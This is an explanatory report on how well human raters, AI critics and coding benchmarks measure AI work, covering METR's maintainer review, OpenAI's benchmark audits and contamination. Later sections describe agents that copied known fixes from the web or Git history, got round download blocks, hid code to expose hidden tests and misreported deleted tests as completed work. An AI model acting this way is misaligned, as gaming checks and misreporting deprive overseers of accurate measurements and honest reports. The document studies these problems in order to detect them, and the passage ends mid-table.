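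The original claim holds only in a narrower form. Training on approval can improve a model's work if the model can do the work properly and the grader can tell when it has. Otherwise, persuading the grader may be an easier way to raise the score. Consistent with this, when Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness in a control experiment, the models gave more correct answers, and the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose much less than it did under training on approval. The conditions are hardest to meet when models do work that their graders could not have done themselves.

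### People judging stronger models

Raters now often face that situation. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave the same difficult questions to more than 420 people and to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The most common human answer was right 49.9% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, people were right 12.5% of the time and the model 19.3%. People did slightly better than the model on one of the three deception tasks.

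Across all the questions, people were right and the model wrong in only 8.9% of cases. Those are the cases in which a human reviewer could have corrected the model. However, these people answered the questions themselves, and checking a finished answer is sometimes easier.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real review work. Its 416 raters judged 3,957 items, including agents' plans that might be unsafe and conversations in which a model might be deceptive. Panels of three raters were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of the items, the people were right and Sonnet was wrong. Shi and colleagues chose tasks that models found hard, so these rates are not typical of everyday use.

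Human reviewers still contributed something that a second model did not, because their errors were less correlated with a model's errors (0.41) than Sonnet's were with those of Google's Gemini (0.60). This is useful because a disagreement can prompt a closer look, whereas *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* notes that nothing is flagged when two models agree. A perfect rule for choosing between the human answer and Sonnet's would have been right 78.0% of the time, but no such rule is available. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of tasks and confidence measures and found that choosing by confidence was, on average, slightly worse than relying on the better of the two sources.

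### More time and expertise

Extra time helps when a task mainly requires careful reading. The answer key for Wen and colleagues' reading task came from people who had no time limit. Extra time helps less when the reviewer lacks the necessary knowledge.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied programmers whom OpenAI paid to review ChatGPT's code. The programmers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each answer, but they caught far fewer deliberately inserted bugs than AI models did. The researchers attribute this mainly to how short the human reviews were, and then to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge, for example of particular code libraries.

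Practice can make reviewers somewhat more accurate. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that unassisted raters' accuracy in fact-checking experiments at Google DeepMind rose from 75.1% to 82.7% as the same pool of people gained experience.

### Assistants that point out flaws

McAleese and colleagues also trained CriticGPT, a model that comments on possible faults in an answer. For code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Reviewers who started from its comments wrote more thorough critiques than reviewers working alone. Other reviewers preferred these assisted critiques more than 60% of the time, according to OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*.

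CriticGPT's main drawback was false alarms. It reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did, and people working with CriticGPT fell in between. The researchers also ran a version of it on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, reviewers who saw the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, a second reviewer gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The critic therefore seems to have found problems that people had missed, although most of its critiques did not lead to a substantially lower rating.

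CriticGPT also learned from human approval, since its reward model predicted how highly people would rate a critique. McAleese and colleagues had programmers insert known bugs into most of the training examples so that the ratings would reflect real faults. People could then check whether a critique had found the bug, which is harder to fake than general insight.

Recent experiments have found a different drawback. Shi and colleagues gave some raters three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a reason. They gave other raters a task that Gemini had divided into parts, with most of the parts already filled in.

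| Form of help | Raters' accuracy where the model was wrong | Change where the model was right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers from Sonnet | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points | 62.5% → 61.7% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points | 62.5% → 64.5% |

Someone who tracked only overall accuracy would have recorded Gemini's help as an improvement of two points, although raters corrected 40% fewer of its errors. A better model would make this loss even harder to see. If Gemini had been right 90% of the time and its help had had the same two effects, overall accuracy would have changed by

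0.9 × 11.5 − 0.1 × 14.4 = +8.9 points

The effect also appeared in safety review. Raters recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans on their own, but only 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's. With help, they also raised fewer false alarms about safe plans, as one would expect if it made them more willing to approve. Shi and colleagues caution that they compared separate conditions and did not establish that the help caused the differences. But *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only team* (2026), published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, reports a similar finding about researchers who checked published studies. AI help brought no measurable advantage, and teams that used it detected fewer major errors.

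Assistants seem to do less harm when they supply evidence without a conclusion. Jain and colleagues tested this on 280 sentences for which their AI fact-checker had low confidence. Some raters saw only its search results and quotations from websites. When the fact-checker's verdict was right, these raters were 79.3% accurate, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. When it was wrong, they did no worse than unassisted raters (64.0% against 61.5%). Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdict were up to 86% accurate when it was right, but did worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong.

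Jain and colleagues then used the fact-checker's verdict where its confidence was high and gave the remaining cases to groups of raters who saw only the evidence. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone. Once raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped them, and showing them the fact-checker's verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

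AI judges have a similar weakness. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that a stronger model's criticism helped weaker models judge code, logic and mathematics, but only if the judge was above a certain level of ability. Some judges that failed merely summarised the criticism. An earlier version of the post recommends checking whether a judge verifies a critique or takes it on trust.

The reviewer's prior knowledge may matter more than the review method. *Confirmation bias* (2026) reanalysed earlier work in which simple forms of assisted review had appeared to succeed. It concluded that the human reviewers probably knew things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

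### Known answers in the sample

A team can find out how well its reviewers are doing by giving them some answers that it already knows to be right or wrong. This gives estimates of t and f, the shares of correct and wrong answers that reviewers approve. Rearranging the earlier formula then gives the share of all answers that are really correct:

c = (approval rate − f) / (t − f)

Suppose reviewers approve 75% of correct answers (t) and 45% of wrong ones (f), and their overall approval rate is 60%. The formula gives 50% correct. After more training, approval rises to 70%, and the team uses the same t and f to conclude that 83% of answers are now correct. But if training has made wrong answers more convincing, so that f is now 65% while t is unchanged, the true figure is still 50%. The team therefore has to measure t and f again on the new model's answers. If f equals t, approval carries no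 information about correctness.

The planted mistakes also have to resemble the model's own. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that inserted bugs differ from the ones models naturally produce. Planted mistakes can show that reviewers are inattentive, but reviewers who catch them all might still miss an error that training has made persuasive.

### What happens when verdicts become rewards

Reviewers sometimes misjudge answers. When a developer uses their verdicts as rewards, training reinforces answers that benefit from these errors as well as answers that are better. Inspection is then less useful as an independent measure, because a high approval rate may mean only that the model has learned what reviewers approve.

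Hiring new reviewers does not necessarily restore that independence. The raters in Wen and colleagues' study had supplied none of the rewards, but they checked answers in much the same way as the grader did, so the trained models misled them. The programming reward involved no people, only two easy tests of the kind that raters tended to write. A different way of checking would have helped, such as the benchmark's full set of tests, a reading without a time limit or, for the robot hand, a second camera. Software maintainers can provide such a check when they review code from a model that was never trained on their verdicts.

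AI reviewers can lose their independence in the same way, and it may not take much optimization. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, selecting the best of ten attempts was enough to produce "judge hacking in certain cases". Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, warns that if developers add a monitor's verdict to the reward, a model may learn to hide its misbehaviour rather than stop it.

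Developers can still train on reviewers' verdicts, but the harm depends on how much error the verdicts contain. Wen and colleagues' models misled people much less when the reward was true correctness. Developers can also train on quick reviews and reserve slower, more careful ones for measurement. If careful reviewers checked 400 random answers from before training and 400 from after it, they could measure the change in correctness to within about seven points. That is precise enough to show that a 14-point rise in approval, like the one in the programming task, did not come from an equal rise in correctness.

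## Benchmark scores checked by people who do the work

Maintainers of a software project are good judges of AI-written code because they decide which code changes to accept and deal with the consequences of bad ones. AI developers usually report coding ability as a score on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of problems that a program marks automatically. SWE-bench Verified was the standard benchmark for about 18 months. In 2026, several groups asked software engineers and other professionals to check what scores like these meant.

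### How SWE-bench Verified scores a change

Each of the benchmark's 500 problems comes from one of 12 software projects written in Python. Someone reported a fault or requested a feature, and a developer wrote a change that the maintainers *merged*, or added to the project's code. The model receives the report or request and the code as it stood before that change, and has to write its own change.

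A program then runs two sets of tests, described in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Some tests fail on the old code and should pass if the change fixes the fault. The others, called regression tests, pass on the old code and should still pass unless the change has broken something they cover. The model never sees the tests, and it gets credit for a problem only if its change passes all of them.

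In one problem, Django, a toolkit for building websites, accepted usernames that ended in an invisible line break. A test of the fix might submit such a name and check that Django rejects it, while regression tests might check that Django still accepts ordinary names. A change that passed both would get full credit even if it was so badly written that no maintainer would want it in the project.

The metric is the percentage of problems solved. Many readers take it to measure how often a model can do a programmer's job, which is closer to the goal.

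### What the maintainers accepted

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the two in a study published in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects. Two maintain scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one maintains the documentation tool Sphinx, and one maintains the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 of the benchmark's problems. The changes came from GPT-5 and four of Anthropic's Claude models, all released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

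Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the other 31 to see whether the tests had rejected good work. The maintainers reviewed each change on GitHub, where such projects are normally developed, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They either accepted it or requested revisions, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being acceptable.

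METR made the review slightly easier for the models than a real one by removing leftover debugging files and asking the maintainers not to penalise a change for lacking new tests. The maintainers had to work without the projects' usual automatic checks, which METR could not run on the old versions of the code.

Maintainers can disagree about a good change, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human changes, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. They rated the average human change as about 90% of the way to acceptable, which suggests that many of the rejections were over taste or small details.

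METR used this 68% as a baseline:

adjusted rate = raw acceptance rate / 0.68

If maintainers accept a model's changes on 34% of the problems, its adjusted rate is 0.34 / 0.68 = 50%. The benchmark score needs no adjustment because all the human changes pass the tests.

Dividing the raw rate by the baseline assumes that the maintainers accept no bad changes. If they accepted 10% of bad changes, a raw rate of 34% would correspond to (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10) = 41% good changes. The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 changes. Its 95% confidence interval is about 55% to 81%, so even if the maintainers accepted no bad changes, the adjusted rate could be anywhere from 42% to 62%.

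On average, the models' benchmark scores were 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points. METR concludes that, even allowing for inconsistency in their decisions, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

METR counted every change that failed the tests as one that maintainers would have rejected, and used the 31 failed changes to check this assumption. They covered 27 problems, and the tests had rejected a change that maintainers would have accepted on only one of them. The sample is small, so the true rate of such errors could be as high as about 19%, but correcting for the observed rate barely altered the results.

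### Reasons for rejection

The maintainers rejected changes mainly for not solving the reported problem, for breaking other code, or for being too long or not following the project's conventions even though they worked. The size of the gap therefore depends on the goal. Someone who only wants a working program on their own computer may not mind unconventional code, but a project that volunteers have to maintain for years cannot ignore it.

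The reasons for rejection also changed from one model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more changes accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also wrote more changes that passed the tests without solving the problem. Acceptance hardly improved with Claude 4 Opus, although many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's improvement was mostly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

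A gap that widened over time would suggest that scores were improving faster than usefulness. METR found some sign of this, but the evidence depends on which results are counted. The numbers in brackets in the table are standard errors.

| Results included | Average difference (points) | Yearly change in the difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 (2.7) | +9.6 (5.5) |
| All five models, without the human baseline | 34.9 (2.2) | +15.5 (4.6) |
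| Only models that were state of the art at release | 20.6 (3.0) | +4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | +21.4 (7.6) |

The average difference is large in every row, but the yearly change is not consistently positive. It nearly disappears when METR leaves out GPT-5, the one model that was not state of the art on this benchmark. METR calls the trend weak evidence.

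METR also cautions that the average difference reflects a single attempt by each model, whereas a human developer would normally get comments from the maintainers and revise the change. Better instructions might have fixed much of the poor style. The study covered part of one benchmark and ran the models with one set of tools, and the maintainers may have recognised some of the human changes. Its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old, so the 24-point figure should not be applied to current models.

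The result helps explain a surprising finding from 2025. METR found that AI tools slowed open-source developers down, at a time when the best models could solve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The slowdown is less surprising if maintainers would have sent many of those solutions back as unfinished.

### Problems with unfair tests

While METR looked mainly at changes that had passed, OpenAI looked at problems that models kept failing and found errors in the opposite direction. OpenAI had helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, when engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark, three to a problem, and kept 500 that seemed fair. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were responsible.

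OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems.

The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the problems, was a test that required a detail of the original solution. One problem was to improve pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails because the tests cannot start.

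In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. One of these problems came from a change to SymPy, a mathematics library, that had fixed three faults. The description mentioned only one, but the tests covered all three, so models often fixed the described fault and still failed.

These flaws roughly limit how high a model can honestly score. If 59.4% of the 138 audited problems are unfair, that is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the others but none of these would score about 84%, not much more than the best model already had. The true limit could be higher, since a model may guess the right function name, or lower, since the 362 easier problems, which OpenAI did not audit, may also include unfair ones.

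### Solutions the models remembered

While auditing the problems, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 that the company considered almost impossible. One required a new Django option called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this option around version 4.1, then included it in its solution.

This is an example of *contamination*, which occurs when a model's training data contains a benchmark's problems or solutions. It is similar to teaching students the questions on a test. Contamination is hard to avoid here because the projects' code and release notes are public, and developers train models on large amounts of public text.

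The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months. This does not prove that memorization caused the rise, because older models may have solved some of them too. But the unfair problems turned out to be useful for detecting contamination, because it is hard for a model to get a hidden function name right without having seen it, while it could solve a fair problem through either skill or memory.

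OpenAI then searched for contamination directly. It gave GPT-5 the description, original solution and tests for each problem, and had it prompt three models for up to 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. A judge model rated how much new detail each reply contained, and another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer. People reviewed the strongest examples before OpenAI published them.

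All three models had memorized details of at least some problems. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for a Django problem from a short extract of the problem's description. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced, word for word, a programmer's comment from the file that a solution had changed. Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's ID number to reproduce the fix for the username fault, including the line numbers.

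These examples show that contamination happened, but not how much it raised anyone's score, because OpenAI did not publish the number of problems each model had memorized. OpenAI reports evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training. It stopped publishing its own scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI had a commercial interest, because Anthropic's models had led this benchmark for most of its history, but outsiders can check its examples against public code.

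### Errors that raise scores and errors that lower them

Overly strict tests and missing instructions lower scores. Tests that are too weak raise scores by letting incomplete solutions pass. Contamination also raises scores, and it helps most on unfair problems, which a model cannot easily solve by skill alone. A model can also raise its score by looking up the solution during the test, and the transcript may be the only place to see that it did.

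Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems, of which 70 are fair, 20 have overly strict tests and 10 have tests so weak that any attempt passes. Two models can each correctly solve 60% of the problems in every group. Model A has memorized nothing, while model B has memorized the details needed to pass 15 of the strict tests.

| Problems | Properly solved by each model | Passed by model A | Passed by model B |
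|---|---|---|---|
| 70 fair | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| 20 with strict tests | 12 | 0 | 15 |
| 10 with weak tests | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 52 | 67 |

The models are equally capable, and both score 60% on the 70 fair problems, but B leads by 15 points on the full benchmark. The benchmark understates A's ability and overstates B's. Correcting only the weak tests would make A's score even less accurate.

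Developers have more reason to look for benchmark errors that lower their models' scores than for errors that raise them. OpenAI began its audit because scores were rising more slowly, which overly strict tests can cause. Weak tests and contamination raise scores, so they are less likely to prompt an investigation. The flaws had been in the benchmark since its release in August 2024, and OpenAI retired it in February 2026.

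Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that peer-reviewed research had warned of such problems for years. He proposes that every leaderboard be published with an audit trail that includes audit results, any requirements hidden in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the problems. In the example above, that second score would have shown that the two models were equal.

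Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October that the AI research group Epoch AI had begun to audit benchmarks from outside. Later that month, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the group had approved one more benchmark, judged three to be flawed, and lacked enough information to judge another four.

### The replacement benchmark

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI had tested the new benchmark for contamination and found much less of it, and no model could reproduce a complete solution. But OpenAI had also found faulty tests in the old benchmark, and its recommendation cited no comparable review of the new benchmark's tests.

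The best score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. OpenAI then audited these tasks as well. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. Two separate reviews examined those tasks more closely.

In one review, AI agents based on OpenAI's Codex investigated each task. They could run the tests, read the surrounding code and study why models had failed, which helped them distinguish a missing instruction from one that a programmer could reasonably infer from the rest of the project. The agents repeated the investigation several times, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other review, five software engineers examined each task. They formed their own opinions before seeing the automated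 analysis and sent disagreements for further review.

| Result, as a share of all 731 tasks | Agents and a researcher | Software engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 27.4% (200) | 34.1% (249) |
| Tasks with tests that were too weak | 4.1% | 9.4% |

The two reviews differed most on weak tests, which the engineers identified more than twice as often as the agents did. This may be because an agent can spot an overly strict test by finding sensible solutions that failed it. When a test is too weak, faulty solutions can pass, so a reviewer has to work out what the test should have checked. The engineers also tended to find several faults in the same task. Their judgements overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases.

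The agents' review was still useful. It found the same broad kinds of fault as the engineers did, and OpenAI notes that such detailed inspection had previously been too expensive at scale. But both reviews started from the same 286 tasks, so neither could find faults that the filter missed, and their agreement is only weak evidence about the other 445 tasks.

OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30% of the tasks were broken, which makes a score of 80.3% look odd. A model that solved every sound task and passed every task with weak tests would score 65.9 + 9.4 = 75.3% by the engineers' count, or 76.7% by the agents' count. The best model must therefore have passed at least 26 tasks that one or both reviews considered unfair in some other way. It may have guessed the missing requirements from the surrounding code or remembered them from training. The reviewers may also have wrongly called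 some tasks broken. Deciding between these explanations would require looking at the model's solutions to those tasks.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and asked for new benchmarks that experienced developers write for testing models. Both benchmarks it audited reused tests from real projects. The original developers wrote each test to check a particular change, whose intended behavior they had often settled in long discussions that models aren't given.

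### Grading finished work by hand

Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own work and, instead of using any automatic tests, graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees. Mantell and Stewart describe the first round, which covered 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data-centre research and experiment planning. Each of six models had its own workspace, roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt per task without human help.

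Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in October, in *We tried to automate Epoch*, that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met an average of 65% of the requirements in that round. They stress that a task scored at 65% still failed, because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

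Partial scores can be misleading. If a task has ten requirements and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it will meet all ten only about 1% of the time. At 82%, it will complete about 14% of tasks, and at 95%, about 60%. Real requirements are not independent, so the exact figures would differ, but a small rise in an already high score can greatly increase the amount of usable work.

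The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark of freelance projects. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the AI gets no credit for a project unless its version is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives a success rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

Epoch repeated its test with six newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the employee standard, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The two leading models scored about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, but were 17 points apart when graded by hand.

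| Models compared | Benchmark index | Graded by hand |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 (October) | 169 and 166 | 65% and 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | Roughly equal | 65% and 82% |

The index would have been little help to someone choosing a model for this kind of work in either October or November. In October, it scored two models differently although people graded their work as equally good, and in November it scored two models about the same although people graded one model's work higher.

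The index may simply measure a different mixture of skills, so this does not mean that anyone inflated the benchmark scores. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that an earlier version of the index put GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind it in software engineering. Two models with equal totals can therefore differ considerably on a particular job. Chance may also have contributed, since a test with so few tasks is imprecise. If the difference between two models varied by about 25 points from task to task, an average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. A 17-point difference would then probably be real, but its size would be very uncertain.

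Hand grading has another bias that makes models look worse over time. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps the test difficult, but the average score then understates how much of Epoch's work they can do.

The main disadvantage is the cost of having people read every result. A model grader would be cheaper, but Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people.

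## Reading transcripts to see how agents reached their scores

A careful review of finished code can miss how an agent produced it. If the agent finds the fix that a project's maintainers merged years ago and copies it, the copy will pass the tests, and the maintainers would probably accept it, since they accepted the original. But the agent has only shown that it can find an existing answer, so someone who wants to know whether it can fix a new fault has to read the transcript.

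### What a transcript adds to a score

A transcript shows the steps that led to a score, which records only how the attempt ended. When two agents succeed with the same score, their transcripts can show that one derived its answer and the other copied it. Transcripts can also show whether an agent failed because it lacked the skill or because its test environment was broken.

Hidden tests can partly show how an agent reached its score. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, withholds up to ten test cases from each problem, without telling the agents, to catch *hardcoding*, which means writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. Hardcoded programs fail the withheld cases, but this method doesn't detect an agent that copied a correct solution.

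People can also use a transcript to compare an agent's report with its actions. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. In one session, an agent that was converting a set of tests deleted one that it couldn't convert. It mentioned the deletion in its reasoning, but its summary listed the conversion as done. Severe overstatement of success and severe evasion of oversight, such as merging code without permission, each occurred in around 2% of sessions.

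The drawback of reading transcripts is their length. An agent may take more than a hundred steps in one attempt, so several hundred attempts can contain close to 100,000 steps. Evaluators therefore often have another model read the transcripts.

### Cursor's audit of 731 attempts

Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, published such an audit in June 2026. It covered 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its "Max" effort setting. Jain explains in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the auditing model read each problem and the full transcript, then judged whether the agent had retrieved the known solution. It classified 63% of the successful attempts as having done so.

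The most common method, which the auditor found in 57% of attempts, was to copy the merged change or the corrected file almost word for word from the public web. In another 9%, the agent searched the project's Git history, a record of the code's successive versions. Cursor's copies of the projects still included versions from after the fix, so the agent could look it up there.

Agents sometimes worked out that a solution must already exist. One problem came from a bug reported in 2019 in jq, a data-processing tool. The agent tried to reproduce the bug, but the test machine had a newer version of jq in which it was already fixed. The agent inferred that someone had solved the problem and searched for the solution. Another agent found a web page that contained a benchmark's hidden tests and reference solution.

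Cursor guarded against one bias by not telling the auditor which attempts had passed. But Jain doesn't report any comparison of the auditor's verdicts with human judgements, so the auditor's error rate is unknown. Many cases are easy to judge, such as when an agent runs a command that downloads the merged change. Others are harder, such as when an agent writes its own solution and then looks at the official one.

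In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) warns that human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable at detecting reward hacking. Efroni's alternative is to plant shortcuts in the tasks and have a program detect their use. A team could also test an auditor on attempts at such tasks, much as it can test human reviewers with answers it knows to be wrong.

Cursor has a commercial interest in the result. It makes a coding model, Composer 2.5, and Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as the company's CursorBench. However, Composer 2.5 depended on the leaked answers more than any other model in the study, so the audit also reflected badly on Cursor.

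### How much the lookups were worth

Cursor established this by rerunning the benchmark in a sealed environment. It removed the Git history until scoring and blocked network access except to approved sites for installing software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73 points in the sealed run, even though retrieved solutions had accounted for 63% of its original score, or about 55 points. The other 32 points came from solutions it derived. If it solved all of those problems again in the sealed run, it must also have solved problems worth about 41 of the 55 points by itself. It therefore didn't need perhaps three-quarters of the answers it had looked up. The second run gives a better estimate of how much the score was inflated than the audit, which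 shows how the model worked.

Some of the 14-point fall may reflect the loss of legitimate help, because sealing the environment also prevents an agent from reading ordinary documentation. The small change for Opus 4.6 suggests that this effect is minor, although a newer model may make better use of documentation.

The sealed run also helps explain how scores on SWE-bench Pro could exceed the limit of about 75–77% implied by OpenAI's audit. Opus 4.8 scored well above that limit with open access and slightly below it without open access. Some tasks are unfair because they depend on function names and requirements that aren't stated, and an agent can get both by copying the original solution.

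Jain gives more detailed results for SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark that covers several programming languages.

| Model and effort setting | Open environment | Sealed environment | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
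| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |

With open access, Anthropic's model appears to have improved by 14.8 points between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. In the sealed environment, it improved by 6.0 points, so about 60% of the apparent progress came from better access to answers. Composer 2.5 also drops from slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in the open environment to clearly behind both in the sealed one.

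Effort also seems to affect the size of the gap. Opus 4.8 gained between 3.8 and 5.2 points from open access at its three lower effort settings, compared with 8.2 and 9.1 at the two highest. Jain also reports that agents tried to hack more often when their instructions told them to keep working without stopping. The gap therefore depends partly on how evaluators run the test.

Whether a lookup counts as cheating depends on the goal. A programmer who finds an existing fix for a bug should normally use it, and Jain accepts that some benchmarks should let agents do the same. But most people read a coding score as a prediction of how well a model will handle bugs that nobody has fixed yet, and retrieved solutions make the score misleading for that purpose.

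Other groups have found similar problems. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), a summary of work by researchers at three Chinese institutions, reports that one of the highest-ranked models lost 21.48 points when they rebuilt SWE-Bench Pro to close four routes to reward hacking. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes agents that, in both training and tests, took fixes from Git history or copied the missing code from other folders on the same machine.

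### Stopping retrieval during training

When retrieval succeeds in training, the grader rewards it and the model learns to do it more often. Poolside, an AI developer, caught this early because the improvement was suspiciously large. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin of its evaluation team, reports that a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose 20% over a weekend during training, to about 64%. That score would have put the model ahead of much larger ones, and no other benchmark showed a similar gain.

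The immediate cause was easy to find. The agent had been taking solutions from Git history. But when the team blocked access to that history and read samples of the agent's work, they found several more layers of reward hacking. The dashboard helped here only because the benchmarks gave conflicting results. A shortcut that worked on all the benchmarks, or raised the score gradually, would have attracted less attention.

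The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team studied the problem while training a coding agent. The team began with the standard protections, removing future versions of the code and the stored links to the projects' online copies. Later in training, agents got around these protections by restoring the links, downloading the project again or fetching its history with other tools.

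The team kept network access because agents need it to install software and read documentation, but added a rule that blocks any command containing both a link to a code repository and a network keyword such as "git", "curl" or "wget". When a command is blocked, the agent receives a message explaining what is prohibited.

The report plots the SWE-bench Verified score against training steps with and without this block. Without it, the agent learned to retrieve solutions with various Git commands as it became more capable. Rogero treats these curves as evidence that training reinforces successful cheating. With the block, the average attempt grew from 50 to 130 turns during training, which the Qwen team interprets as an emerging ability to work on longer tasks.

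A rising score would look much the same on a dashboard in either case. Longer attempts don't prove honest work either, since an agent could spend the extra turns looking for a way around the block. The team's main evidence is that people read transcripts and found that reward hacking had been "effectively eliminated". The report doesn't give how many transcripts they read. If they had read 100 at random and found no hacks, the true rate could still have been as high as 3%.

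The rule also matches only certain text, so it would miss a short Python program that downloads a file without using any of the blocked words, or a later release of the same software that an agent installs as an ordinary package. Someone has to keep reading transcripts to see whether agents have found such routes.

A later Qwen paper, *The Verification Horizon* (2026), lists signs that a reader can look for. An agent may search a code-hosting site for the exact title of the bug report, download a patch file, or write to the tests folder after acknowledging that it shouldn't. Some signs are ambiguous, such as adapting a solution to the visible tests, which honest programmers also do to some extent.

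### When the transcript makes a score unusable

Evaluators who find the hacks cannot always correct the score. METR, the research organisation that had maintainers review AI-written code, faced this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model can complete about half the time.

Rogero reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on these tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. On one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR declined to treat the results as a robust measure of what the model could do.

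A simple example shows why. Suppose that a model makes 100 attempts, of which 50 succeed honestly, 20 succeed by cheating and 30 fail.

| Treatment of the 20 cheating attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 50% |
| Leave them out | 62.5% |
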